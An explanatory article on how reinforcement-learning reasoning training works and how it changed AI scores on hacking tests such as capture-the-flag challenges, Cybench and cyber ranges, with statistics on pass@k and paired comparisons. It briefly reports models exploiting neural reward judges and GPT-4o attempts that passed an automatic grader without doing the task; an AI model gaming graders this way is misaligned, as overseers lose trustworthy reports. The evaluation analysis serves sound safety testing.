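# How reasoning training changes AI performance on agent tasks and hacking tests

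## What reasoning training is and how hacking tests work

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to improve a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, has it write a long chain of thought before each answer, and adjusts it to make chains that end in correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and other leading developers followed.

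Since then, language models have become far better at breaking into computer systems and at agent tasks, in which a model works on a computer through many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. Developers and governments test hacking ability closely, because a model that can find and use security weaknesses could help attackers as well as defenders. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked back over two years of such tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reported that the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, while the newest model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. It is harder to say how much of that rise came from reasoning training, because over the same two years developers also gave models more text to work with, practice with tools and newer base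 models, and testers changed the tests.

### From a chat model to a reasoning model

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its methods in unusual detail, used 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of its paper on reasoning training. The resulting base model continues any text it receives but makes a poor assistant.

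Two further stages turn the pretrained model into a chat model. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it to imitate example conversations with good replies. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

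Neither stage directly rewards getting a hard problem right. DeepSeek's researchers argue that example replies also often omit the reflection and checking a solver needs, so a model trained to copy them may never learn to do either. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the examples and trained the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer after them. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The team did not use a neural network to judge these problems because they had found that a model learns to exploit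 such a judge during long training.

OpenAI has described what its training achieves but not the algorithm, so this section covers DeepSeek's version in detail. The general method is still in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed reinforcement learning alongside pre-training among the sources of the model's abilities.

### One step of training

DeepSeek's algorithm has the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In each step Guo and colleagues took 32 questions and had the model write 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ. Each could run to 32,768 tokens at first, and to twice that later in training. After a program has scored the attempts, every attempt gets an "advantage", which measures how it did compared with the other attempts at the same question:

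advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. Ignoring the format reward, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, which is the formula *Scene-R1* (2025) gives when it applies the method to 3D scenes. Dividing by one less than the group size, a common default in statistics software, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

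The algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the text of the two correct attempts more probable and the text of the six wrong ones less probable. These small changes add up over thousands of steps.

Because the score is relative, a rare success gets a large reward. If one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. When every attempt at a question succeeds, or every one fails, the rewards do not vary and the model learns nothing from the group. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards questions on which no attempt succeeds. With any of these methods, a hacking task that the model never solves provides no training signal, even if some of the attempts were promising.

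The method is also crude because it gives each attempt a single number, so a good idea in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate at each point how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek dropped that network because it is usually about as large as the model and because predicting the final result from a partial chain of thought is hard.

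GRPO also has two ways of limiting how much the model changes. DeepSeek generated attempts in batches of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, so by the later steps the model already differed from the version that generated the attempts. A clipping rule limits how far any one attempt can move the model from that version. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

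After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought had grown much longer, though no reward depended on length. They increasingly included checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became common. The researchers describe these habits as something the model developed by itself, which is accurate in that the reward did not specify them. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the base model's pre-training data contained a good deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Since this kind of training can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, the base model probably already checked its work some of the time.

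DeepSeek's large gains came on problems whose answers could be checked quickly, and the method does not guarantee that they carry over to an agent task that takes forty commands. The publicly released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through extra rounds of training on example conversations and preferences, mostly to make it readable and pleasant to use. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It also had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking a single attempt takes so long, and Guo and colleagues report no great improvement over V3 on software engineering tests.

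### Training, longer thinking and tool use

A new reasoning model usually differs from the chat model before it in at least three ways, so a higher test score alone does not show which difference caused the improvement.

Reasoning training changes the model's weights before release. Longer thinking at test time leaves the weights unchanged. The tester lets the same model write more before it answers, or runs it many times and combines the results. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reasoning training and with longer thinking. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem and 83.3% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64. The same method raised the score of GPT-4o, the company's chat model, from 9.3% to 13.4%, still far below o1's score with one attempt. Training may not explain the whole gap, because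 o1 also writes much more in each attempt and OpenAI ran it at the highest setting.

The effects of reasoning training and longer thinking are hard to separate because training itself lengthens the chains of thought. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in R1-Zero's training, the model's score and the length of its answers jumped together. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI tried to estimate the two effects separately using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without "extended thinking". Assuming that 3.7 Sonnet was the older 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, it found that the training and the longer thinking contributed roughly equally to the gains on mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain, and the two contributions clearly overlap, since even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much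 as the older one.

Training on tool use is also reinforcement learning, but on tasks where the model has to issue commands or searches and respond to the results. Without it, a model can reason well and still be a poor agent. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) includes results from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unaided. In a basic agent set-up, early versions of o1 made sensible plans but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning both to use tools and to judge when to use them. Any comparison of o1 with o3 therefore includes the effect of this tool-use training.

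### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software called the scaffold gives the model the task and a description of the tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the total amount of text it may read and write.

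*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop its usual form of thought, then action, then observation. An action affects the outside world and returns an observation. A thought only adds to the text the model uses to choose its next action, so the model can use thoughts to note what is done, what remains and what has gone wrong.

Their model, Google's PaLM, had no reasoning training, but the researchers gave it a few worked examples in the prompt. In a text game about household chores, it beat agents trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. On two sets of factual questions, where the actions were Wikipedia searches, adding thoughts to actions helped by only about two points. Yao and colleagues checked a sample from one of those sets by hand and found that bad reasoning caused 47% of the agent's failures. In one frequent pattern, the model kept repeating its earlier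 thoughts and actions. Another 23% of failures began with a search that returned nothing useful.

The loop is older than reasoning training, and a chat model can run it. Testers still use it. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses simulated-network results from a plain ReAct-style agent with standard security tools, though its runs could use up to 100 million tokens. Reasoning training might change the quality of the thoughts inside the loop.

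### An invented hacking challenge

Hacking tests for AI draw heavily on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a sport for human hackers. The player gets a deliberately vulnerable system with a secret string, the flag, hidden in it. The player solves the challenge by recovering the flag.

A hacking test might be built around the website of a small-town library. The agent receives the site's address and one hint, that the flag is in the head librarian's private notes. It first splits the job into steps: learn what an ordinary member can do on the site, find a place where the site doesn't check who is making a request, use that flaw to open the notes, and copy out the flag. This is task decomposition, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals that the agent can pursue and check one at a time.

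Plan revision means changing or dropping a plan in response to results. For example, the agent might open a member's account, look around and decide that the login form is the likely weak point, only to get the same refusal on half a dozen attempts. A poor agent would then make another, almost identical attempt, while a better one would note that the login form seems secure, review the pages it has seen and remember an old feature for printing loan records.

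The printing feature turns out not to check permissions properly, but the agent gets no credit just for noticing this. It still has to write a request that makes the feature print the librarian's notes, and fix the request when a formatting error makes the first version fail. This step is called exploitation, which means using a weakness to do something the system's rules are supposed to prevent, in this case reading someone else's notes. The agent then submits the string it finds in the notes, and a program checks it.

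An agent can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. OpenAI found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at breaking security tasks into subtasks, reasoning about strategy and revising failed plans. It also found that they sometimes executed a good insight badly or stuck with an initial strategy that was not working. Breaking down tasks and revising plans resemble the habits R1-Zero developed in mathematics, which is some reason to expect reasoning training to help with them. Exploitation depends more on detailed technical knowledge, much of it from pre-training, and on skill with tools.

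### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

OpenAI tested o1 on more than a hundred challenges from real competitions, at high-school, college and professional level. They fell into the categories that most contests use:

- In web challenges the flag sits on a machine running a flawed web application, and the player has to exploit the application over the network.
- Reverse engineering challenges supply a program without an explanation. The player works out what it does and where its weakness lies.
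- Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", involves finding inputs that make a running program misbehave and give up the flag.
- Cryptography challenges supply an encrypted flag, or a remote system that protects the flag with cryptography.

The remaining tasks fall into a miscellaneous category. The mix of categories affects how to interpret an average score, because a cryptography puzzle can be close to a mathematics problem, solved mostly in the chain of thought, while a web challenge may take dozens of exchanges with a server.

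CTFs are useful for testing AI because their scoring is automatic and unambiguous. This scoring would also make them usable as training problems. People compete in CTFs too, so testers can compare AI and human results directly. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite contests. In one of the hardest of that year, it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competition.

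Even an expert-level CTF tests particular skills in isolation. AISI points out that a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and can occupy skilled people for days or weeks. A cyber range tests whether an attacker can carry out such a chain on a simulated network. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network, the attacker must take 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones: looking over the network, breaking into one machine, stealing credentials there, using them to reach the next, and so on. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

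Because a range is longer than a CTF, the agent has to keep track of which credentials it holds and which routes it has already ruled out. A CTF's designer has usually guaranteed that the system the player is given contains the answer, but most machines in a range only lead to other machines. Small chances of failure also add up over many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of getting past each of 32 steps would finish the whole range about one time in five.

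Ranges give partial credit, while flag challenges record only whether the agent finishes. AISI reported that in its April 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It reported that a newer version of the model later finished in 6 of 10. AISI's ranges were easier to attack than a real company because they had no active defenders and didn't penalize the agent for actions that would set off alarms.

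Testers now often combine several kinds of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, covers short, well-defined challenges, attack scenarios that the model must complete from start to finish, and a search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

### Counting successes: pass@k

A model that fails a challenge once may solve it on the next try, so testers run each task several times. They usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI's o1 results on CTFs, for instance, are pass@12.

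The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and see whether any works, but the answer then depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a better estimate. Make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c successes. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. For a whole test, one averages over the tasks.

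If a model solves a task once in 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 1/16, or about 0.06. Its pass@12 is the chance that 12 of those attempts, picked at random, include the successful one. There are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to pick 12 attempts, and C(15, 12) = 455 of them contain only failures, so pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. The same 16 attempts can therefore be used to say that the model nearly always fails the task or that it usually solves it, depending on whether pass@1 or pass@12 is reported.

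| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | above 0.99 |

A single lucky run raises pass@12 from 0 to 0.75. The formula is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but its result varies too much unless n is well above k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100. They also warn against the shortcut 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, because it is biased. It would give 0.54 in this example. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the attempts must be independent, which for agents means resetting the target system each time and carrying over no notes between attempts.

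The right value of k depends on the use. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model gets when someone who already knows the tests picks its best attempt. This is realistic in a CTF, because the flag shows the player which attempt worked. An attacker who can retry against a real target without being noticed is in a similar position. On a monitored network, noisy failures may prevent further attempts, so pass@1 is the better guide.

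## 2024: chat models and the first reasoning models on the same tests

In August 2024, a month before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI published hacking scores for GPT-4o, its main chat model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers 172 CTF challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level. The model worked on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, and had up to 30 rounds of tool use in each attempt. With 10 attempts at each challenge, it solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones.

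OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but it often did not try another strategy when the first one failed. In other attempts, it missed the key insight, carried out its strategy badly, or filled its context window (the limited amount of text a model can read at once) by printing large files.

GPT-4o also did badly on long agent tasks outside security. OpenAI gave it jobs such as setting up another language model on a cloud server, and it never completed one in 100 trials. It usually managed single steps, such as logging in to a machine, but spent much of its time trying to fix simple mistakes by trial and error. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but people who read them found that the model had not done the task. In one, it had started the right kind of web server with no language model behind it.

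### OpenAI's scores for o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Its testers gave the model 12 attempts per challenge and 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI reported most of its results for a near-final version, which solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%, respectively. OpenAI said the professional scores were higher than the collegiate ones because the professional set was much larger and more varied, and because most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen.

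The testers judged the o1 models better than GPT-4o at dividing up tasks and revising plans, but listed similar weaknesses to those they had found in GPT-4o a month earlier. The main difference is that GPT-4o "often" failed to switch strategy, while the o1 models "sometimes" failed to do so.

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full o1 and published its scores next to new ones for o1-preview. The older model, o1-preview, scored higher at every level. Its scores had also risen since September, which OpenAI attributed to an "updated evaluation methodology" without explaining what it had updated.

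| Model tested | Published | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, new method | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

o1-preview scored 0% on the collegiate challenges in September, the same as GPT-4o in August. Its rise to 25% in December came entirely from the new test method, so comparing GPT-4o's August score with o1-preview's December score would wrongly credit the gain to reasoning training.

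The high-school scores have a similar problem. The near-final o1-preview scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o, and the final version scored about 16 points higher than the near-final one. OpenAI reports that the final version roughly matched a research version without the extra safety training, which suggests that this training had lowered the near-final version's score. A late adjustment to o1-preview therefore raised its score about twice as much as the step from GPT-4o to the near-final version did.

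The extra attempts, at least, cannot explain much. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, going from 10 attempts to 12 raises its chance of at least one success by

(1 − p)^10 − (1 − p)^12

The two extra attempts could add at most 6.7 percentage points, and only if the model had about an 8.7% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt. There is no such limit on what the doubled rounds of tool use could add. The challenges may have differed too, since OpenAI describes four categories for GPT-4o and five for the o1 models. In September, OpenAI included GPT-4o in a chart of 12-attempt results but didn't print its scores.

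The December scores for o1-preview and o1 are easier to compare because OpenAI presented them together under its updated method, but both are reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show how chat models perform. OpenAI said o1 scored lower mostly because o1-preview was better at following instructions. The o1 it tested was again a near-final version, and in September the final version of o1-preview had scored much higher than the near-final one. The collegiate set was also fairly small, so a handful of challenges may account for the gap between o1's 13% and o1-preview's 25%.

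### Cybench

OpenAI's set of challenges is private, so other researchers could not rerun the tests. In August 2024 a group at Stanford University published *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set that anyone can use, with 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. *Cybench* rates the difficulty of each challenge by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team to solve it took during the contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The ratings are therefore based on human performance, whereas many contests assign points before anyone has played.

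Zhang and colleagues expected many of the challenges to be too hard for the models of the time, so they also divided each into subtasks, which are questions with checkable answers that lead towards the flag. One challenge involves a login page protected by one-time passwords. The first question asks which file contains the account credentials, the next three concern the flaw in the password check, and the last asks for the flag. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw but answered the other four questions correctly, including the one asking for the flag.

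This gives three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of challenges a model solves without seeing the subtasks.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after going through the subtasks in order.
- Subtask performance is the average share of subtask questions it answers correctly, so the GPT-4o run above would count as 4/5.

All eight models used the same scaffold. At each step, it prompted the model to write a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log of its progress, and then a command. The model could see the original task and only its last three exchanges with the system. It had one attempt at each challenge, with 15 steps when unguided and 5 steps per subtask when guided. The output limit for most models was 2,000 tokens per step. The researchers raised it to 32,768 for o1-preview, which often returned an empty response under the lower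 limit, presumably after using all its tokens on its chain of thought.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
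| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The only reasoning model in the table, o1-preview, answered the most subtask questions correctly but found only four of the 40 flags, with or without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's chat model, found seven without guidance, and GPT-4o found seven with guidance. These results fit OpenAI's description of a model with good insights but poor execution.

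The differences at the top are small, however. With 40 challenges and one attempt at each, the standard error on a score of 17.5% is about 6 points, and only three challenges separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have benefited from contamination, since its training data ran to April 2024, later than that of the other models. Zhang and colleagues had difficulty determining how much this helped. Nearly all the challenges the other models solved came out after their training data ended.

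First solve time predicted the models' results well. Of the challenges that the first human team solved within 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model without guidance. No model solved a challenge that took the first team longer. Zhang and colleagues think the models struggled to reach insights that take experts time. On the hardest challenge, even a hint about the right technique did not help.

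The researchers then tried other scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, counting the best of three attempts. Both models solved 17.5% of the challenges with the original scaffold. A fuller terminal, which let the agent keep programs running between commands, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20% and lowered GPT-4o to 10%. When the models wrote only commands, without the reflection, plan, thought and log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 15% and GPT-4o to 12.5%. Writing out their reasoning therefore helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve one more challenge out of 40 and GPT-4o two more. Zhang and colleagues did not try the other scaffolds with o1-preview, so its score of 10% might partly reflect a poor fit with the original one.

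### METR's test of o1-preview

METR's results make a poor fit more plausible. METR tested o1-preview on its own set of multi-step tasks, including software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled with tools and did worse than existing public models, even though it seemed better at planning and at writing code in one go.

METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths. The o1 models advised other models on what to do, and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the basic scaffold. METR concluded that o1-preview and o1-mini were no more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model it had tested, but that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the o1 models' capabilities.

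The comparison is uneven because the adapted agent did more computation at each step and relied partly on other models. But METR tried similar changes with other models, and OpenAI reports that the effects were smaller and mixed. If the extra computation were the whole explanation, those models should have improved about as much. It looks as though o1-preview already had abilities that it couldn't show with the basic scaffold.

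METR had access to o1-preview only from September 3 to September 9. Only a small proportion of the agent's remaining failures seemed to METR to reflect fundamental limits of the model, and it expected better results from more computation or a little extra training. The adapted agent also made some real progress on two of seven separate AI research tasks. It performed somewhat below the best public model, although METR considered the comparison imprecise because of problems with the speed of OpenAI's service.

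An earlier version of the full o1 showed the same pattern that autumn. In a basic scaffold, it seemed to do worse than a public model. In an adapted scaffold that chose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the basic scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task. Even with the adapted scaffold, METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as incorrect tool calls rather than by the task being too hard. OpenAI notes in the o1 card that METR did not know which tool-call format OpenAI had used in training.

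### The American and British test of o1

The most careful comparison of 2024 came from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), which tested a version of o1 before its December release. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

US AISI used the 40 Cybench challenges after fixing bugs in some of them. Its agent ran in a ReAct-style loop and had better tools than the original Cybench agent, including one for turning compiled programs back into readable code. It also kept a record of all its earlier steps, not just the last three. Each model made 10 attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Three of the models already had Cybench results from Zhang and colleagues' scaffold, so we can see how much the change of method mattered.

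| Model | Zhang and colleagues, one attempt | US AISI, pass@1 | US AISI, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | not tested | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | not tested | 34.5% | 45.0% |

All three scored higher with US AISI's agent, and o1-preview gained the most, moving from slightly behind GPT-4o to slightly ahead. The models also solved challenges above the earlier 11-minute limit. Even GPT-4o sometimes solved two challenges that had taken the first human team 20 and 32 minutes, and o1-preview solved both in every attempt. The hardest challenge any model solved had taken the first human team 75 minutes.

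The most useful figures on the effect of reasoning training are those for OpenAI's own models. Over 10 attempts, GPT-4o solved 11 of the 40 challenges, o1-preview 14 and o1 18. The standard errors on these scores are 7 or 8 percentage points, so the ranges for models with neighboring scores overlap. But those errors mostly reflect which challenges happen to be in the set, and every model faced the same ones. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more. It was therefore fairly clearly the best of the five models on these 40 challenges, but it is less certain to have the same lead on a new set.

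All three extra challenges were in cryptography, where puzzles can resemble the mathematics problems on which reasoning models had improved so much. o1 solved two of the three only rarely, one in three out of ten attempts and the other in just one.

US AISI gave every model the same number of messages, but not the same number of tokens, and reasoning models write much more per message. The institutes acknowledge that most of their comparisons do not control for cost. They also tracked how scores rose as the agents used more messages, and found that o1 was no quicker than the most efficient other model but kept solving challenges after the others had largely stopped. This could mean o1 was better at changing course after a failure, which GPT-4o had struggled with in August.

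UK AISI used a broader set of 47 challenges, and o1 did not lead on them. Experts wrote 32 of them privately, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training, and the other 15 came from a public contest. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% within 10 attempts and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the "apprentice" level, meant to match one to three years of professional experience, o1 solved 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%. There were only 13 apprentice-level challenges, so the 10-point gap is about one challenge. UK AISI also had a few tasks that tested whether models could plan and carry out longer attacks, and o1 completed none of those at apprentice level or above.

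The institutes tested ordinary agent tasks as well, again with mixed results:

- On nine machine-learning tasks, US AISI scored the starting program as 0% and the best human result as 100%. GPT-4o averaged 24%, o1-preview 49% and o1 48%.
- On short software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67%.
- On the hardest set of research questions that required web browsing, o1 succeeded in 26% of attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12%.
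- On tasks that take an expert an hour or more, o1 averaged 12% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22%, but this comparison covers only three kinds of task.

Developers could evidently make a model a much better agent without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 30% to 49% on the machine-learning tasks between its June and October versions, both of which were chat models. The doubling of the average score from GPT-4o to o1-preview on the same tasks is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of reasoning training than it first seems.

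The version of o1 in these tests also made faulty tool calls and formatted its output incorrectly, so the institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. On one set of tasks with tools that might contain bugs, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview. The institutes warned that a version better optimized for tool use might score higher on many of the tests. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, described o1 as largely on par with the other models except for its additional abilities in cryptography challenges.

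### What was reasonable to believe at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, it was reasonable to believe that reasoning training had made OpenAI's models somewhat better on hacking tests. The best evidence was US AISI's comparison, because it ran GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 with the same agent on the same challenges. The comparison did not reliably show how large the effect was. The o1 models wrote more per message than GPT-4o, which probably helped them, and their trouble with tools probably hurt them. OpenAI also described o1's pre-training only in general terms, which leaves open whether a better base model accounted for part of the gain.

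Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat o1-preview in most of these tests, and it also scored above o1 in the British ones, so the evidence did not suggest that reasoning models were already the best hacking agents in general. No model was close to a skilled professional. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 as low. US AISI's results were consistent with those ratings, since no model solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

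Low scores in 2024 were weak evidence that scores would stay low, because many of o1's failures involved tools. If METR was right that about 70% of them were spurious, a developer could remove many by training the model to use tools properly, without improving its reasoning. OpenAI also described its risk tests as a lower bound, because different scaffolds or further training might bring out more capability. But better tool use would not supply the insights that the hardest Cybench challenges required, and o1 had failed the apprentice-level tasks in planning and carrying out attacks.

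The scores soon rose. By August 2025 OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school challenges because they had become too easy to be informative, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and o3 led on the collegiate ones. These later models were also trained to use tools, so it is unclear from their scores how much of the improvement came from reasoning. A more direct test would run the same model with extended reasoning on and then off, which none of the 2024 comparisons did.

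## 2025 and 2026: the same model with and without extended reasoning

In 2025, developers began releasing models that can run with or without a long chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. OpenAI's GPT-5 instead has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. These controls let testers change the amount of thinking while keeping the weights, scaffold and tasks the same.

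Comparing the same model with thinking on and off measures how much thinking first helps a model that has already had reasoning training. It does not measure the effect of the training, because the weights keep the changes from training even when thinking is off. To include that effect, a tester has to compare a chat model with a reasoning model built on the same base, and developers rarely publish enough detail to rule out other differences.

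### Shanghai AI Lab's pairs

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes both kinds of comparison. The researchers ran 18 models on the 40 professional-level Cybench challenges, using a ReAct-style agent on Kali Linux with internet access. Each model had one run per challenge and could submit up to three flags. A run ended after 30 messages, or about 15 commands. The American testers of o1 had allowed 100 messages.

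The researchers also gave the models the 2024 AIME and GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and other tool use. On GAIA, they counted a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, with up to 75 messages per attempt. In the table below, the first score in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Pair | AIME 2024 | Cybench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
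| Qwen-2.5-32b and QwQ-32b | 23.3%, 70.0% | 2.5%, 10.0% | 13.3%, 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 53.3%, 86.7% | 10.0%, 25.0% | 20.0%, 50.3% |
| Qwen-3-8b, thinking off and on | 20.0%, 56.7% | 0%, 5.0% | 12.7%, 13.3% |
| Qwen-3-32b, thinking off and on | 33.3%, 76.7% | 5.0%, 17.5% | 33.9%, 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 30.0%, 60.0% | 20.0%, 22.5% | 56.4%, 60.0% |

QwQ-32b is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen 2.5, so the first two rows compare a chat model with a reasoning model. The other three rows compare the same model with and without extended reasoning.

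All five pairs improved on Cybench, and Shanghai AI Lab concludes that reasoning makes models better at CTFs and therefore riskier. But the percentages hide small numbers. Qwen-2.5-32b's 2.5% is one challenge out of 40, and QwQ-32b's 10% is four. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this difference. Take the five successes as given, and work out how often a random split of them between two sets of 40 attempts would be at least as uneven as one and four:

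p = 2 × [C(40, 0) × C(40, 5) + C(40, 1) × C(40, 4)] / C(80, 5) ≈ 0.36

So even if the two models were equally good, a difference this large would appear about 36% of the time.

The test treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated, although both models faced the same challenges. Accounting for this still wouldn't make the difference statistically significant. In the best case for QwQ-32b, it solved the same challenge as Qwen-2.5-32b plus three more, and three such differences would all favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

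The evidence from each of the other pairs is not much stronger. Qwen-3-32b solved two challenges without reasoning and seven with it (p ≈ 0.15), and DeepSeek went from four to ten (p ≈ 0.14). Qwen-3-8b went from none to two, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained one. Together the five pairs solved 15 of 200 without reasoning and 32 of 200 with it. If reasoning made no difference, all five would move in the same direction only about one time in 16. Reasoning probably helped, but all the pairs faced the same 40 challenges, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

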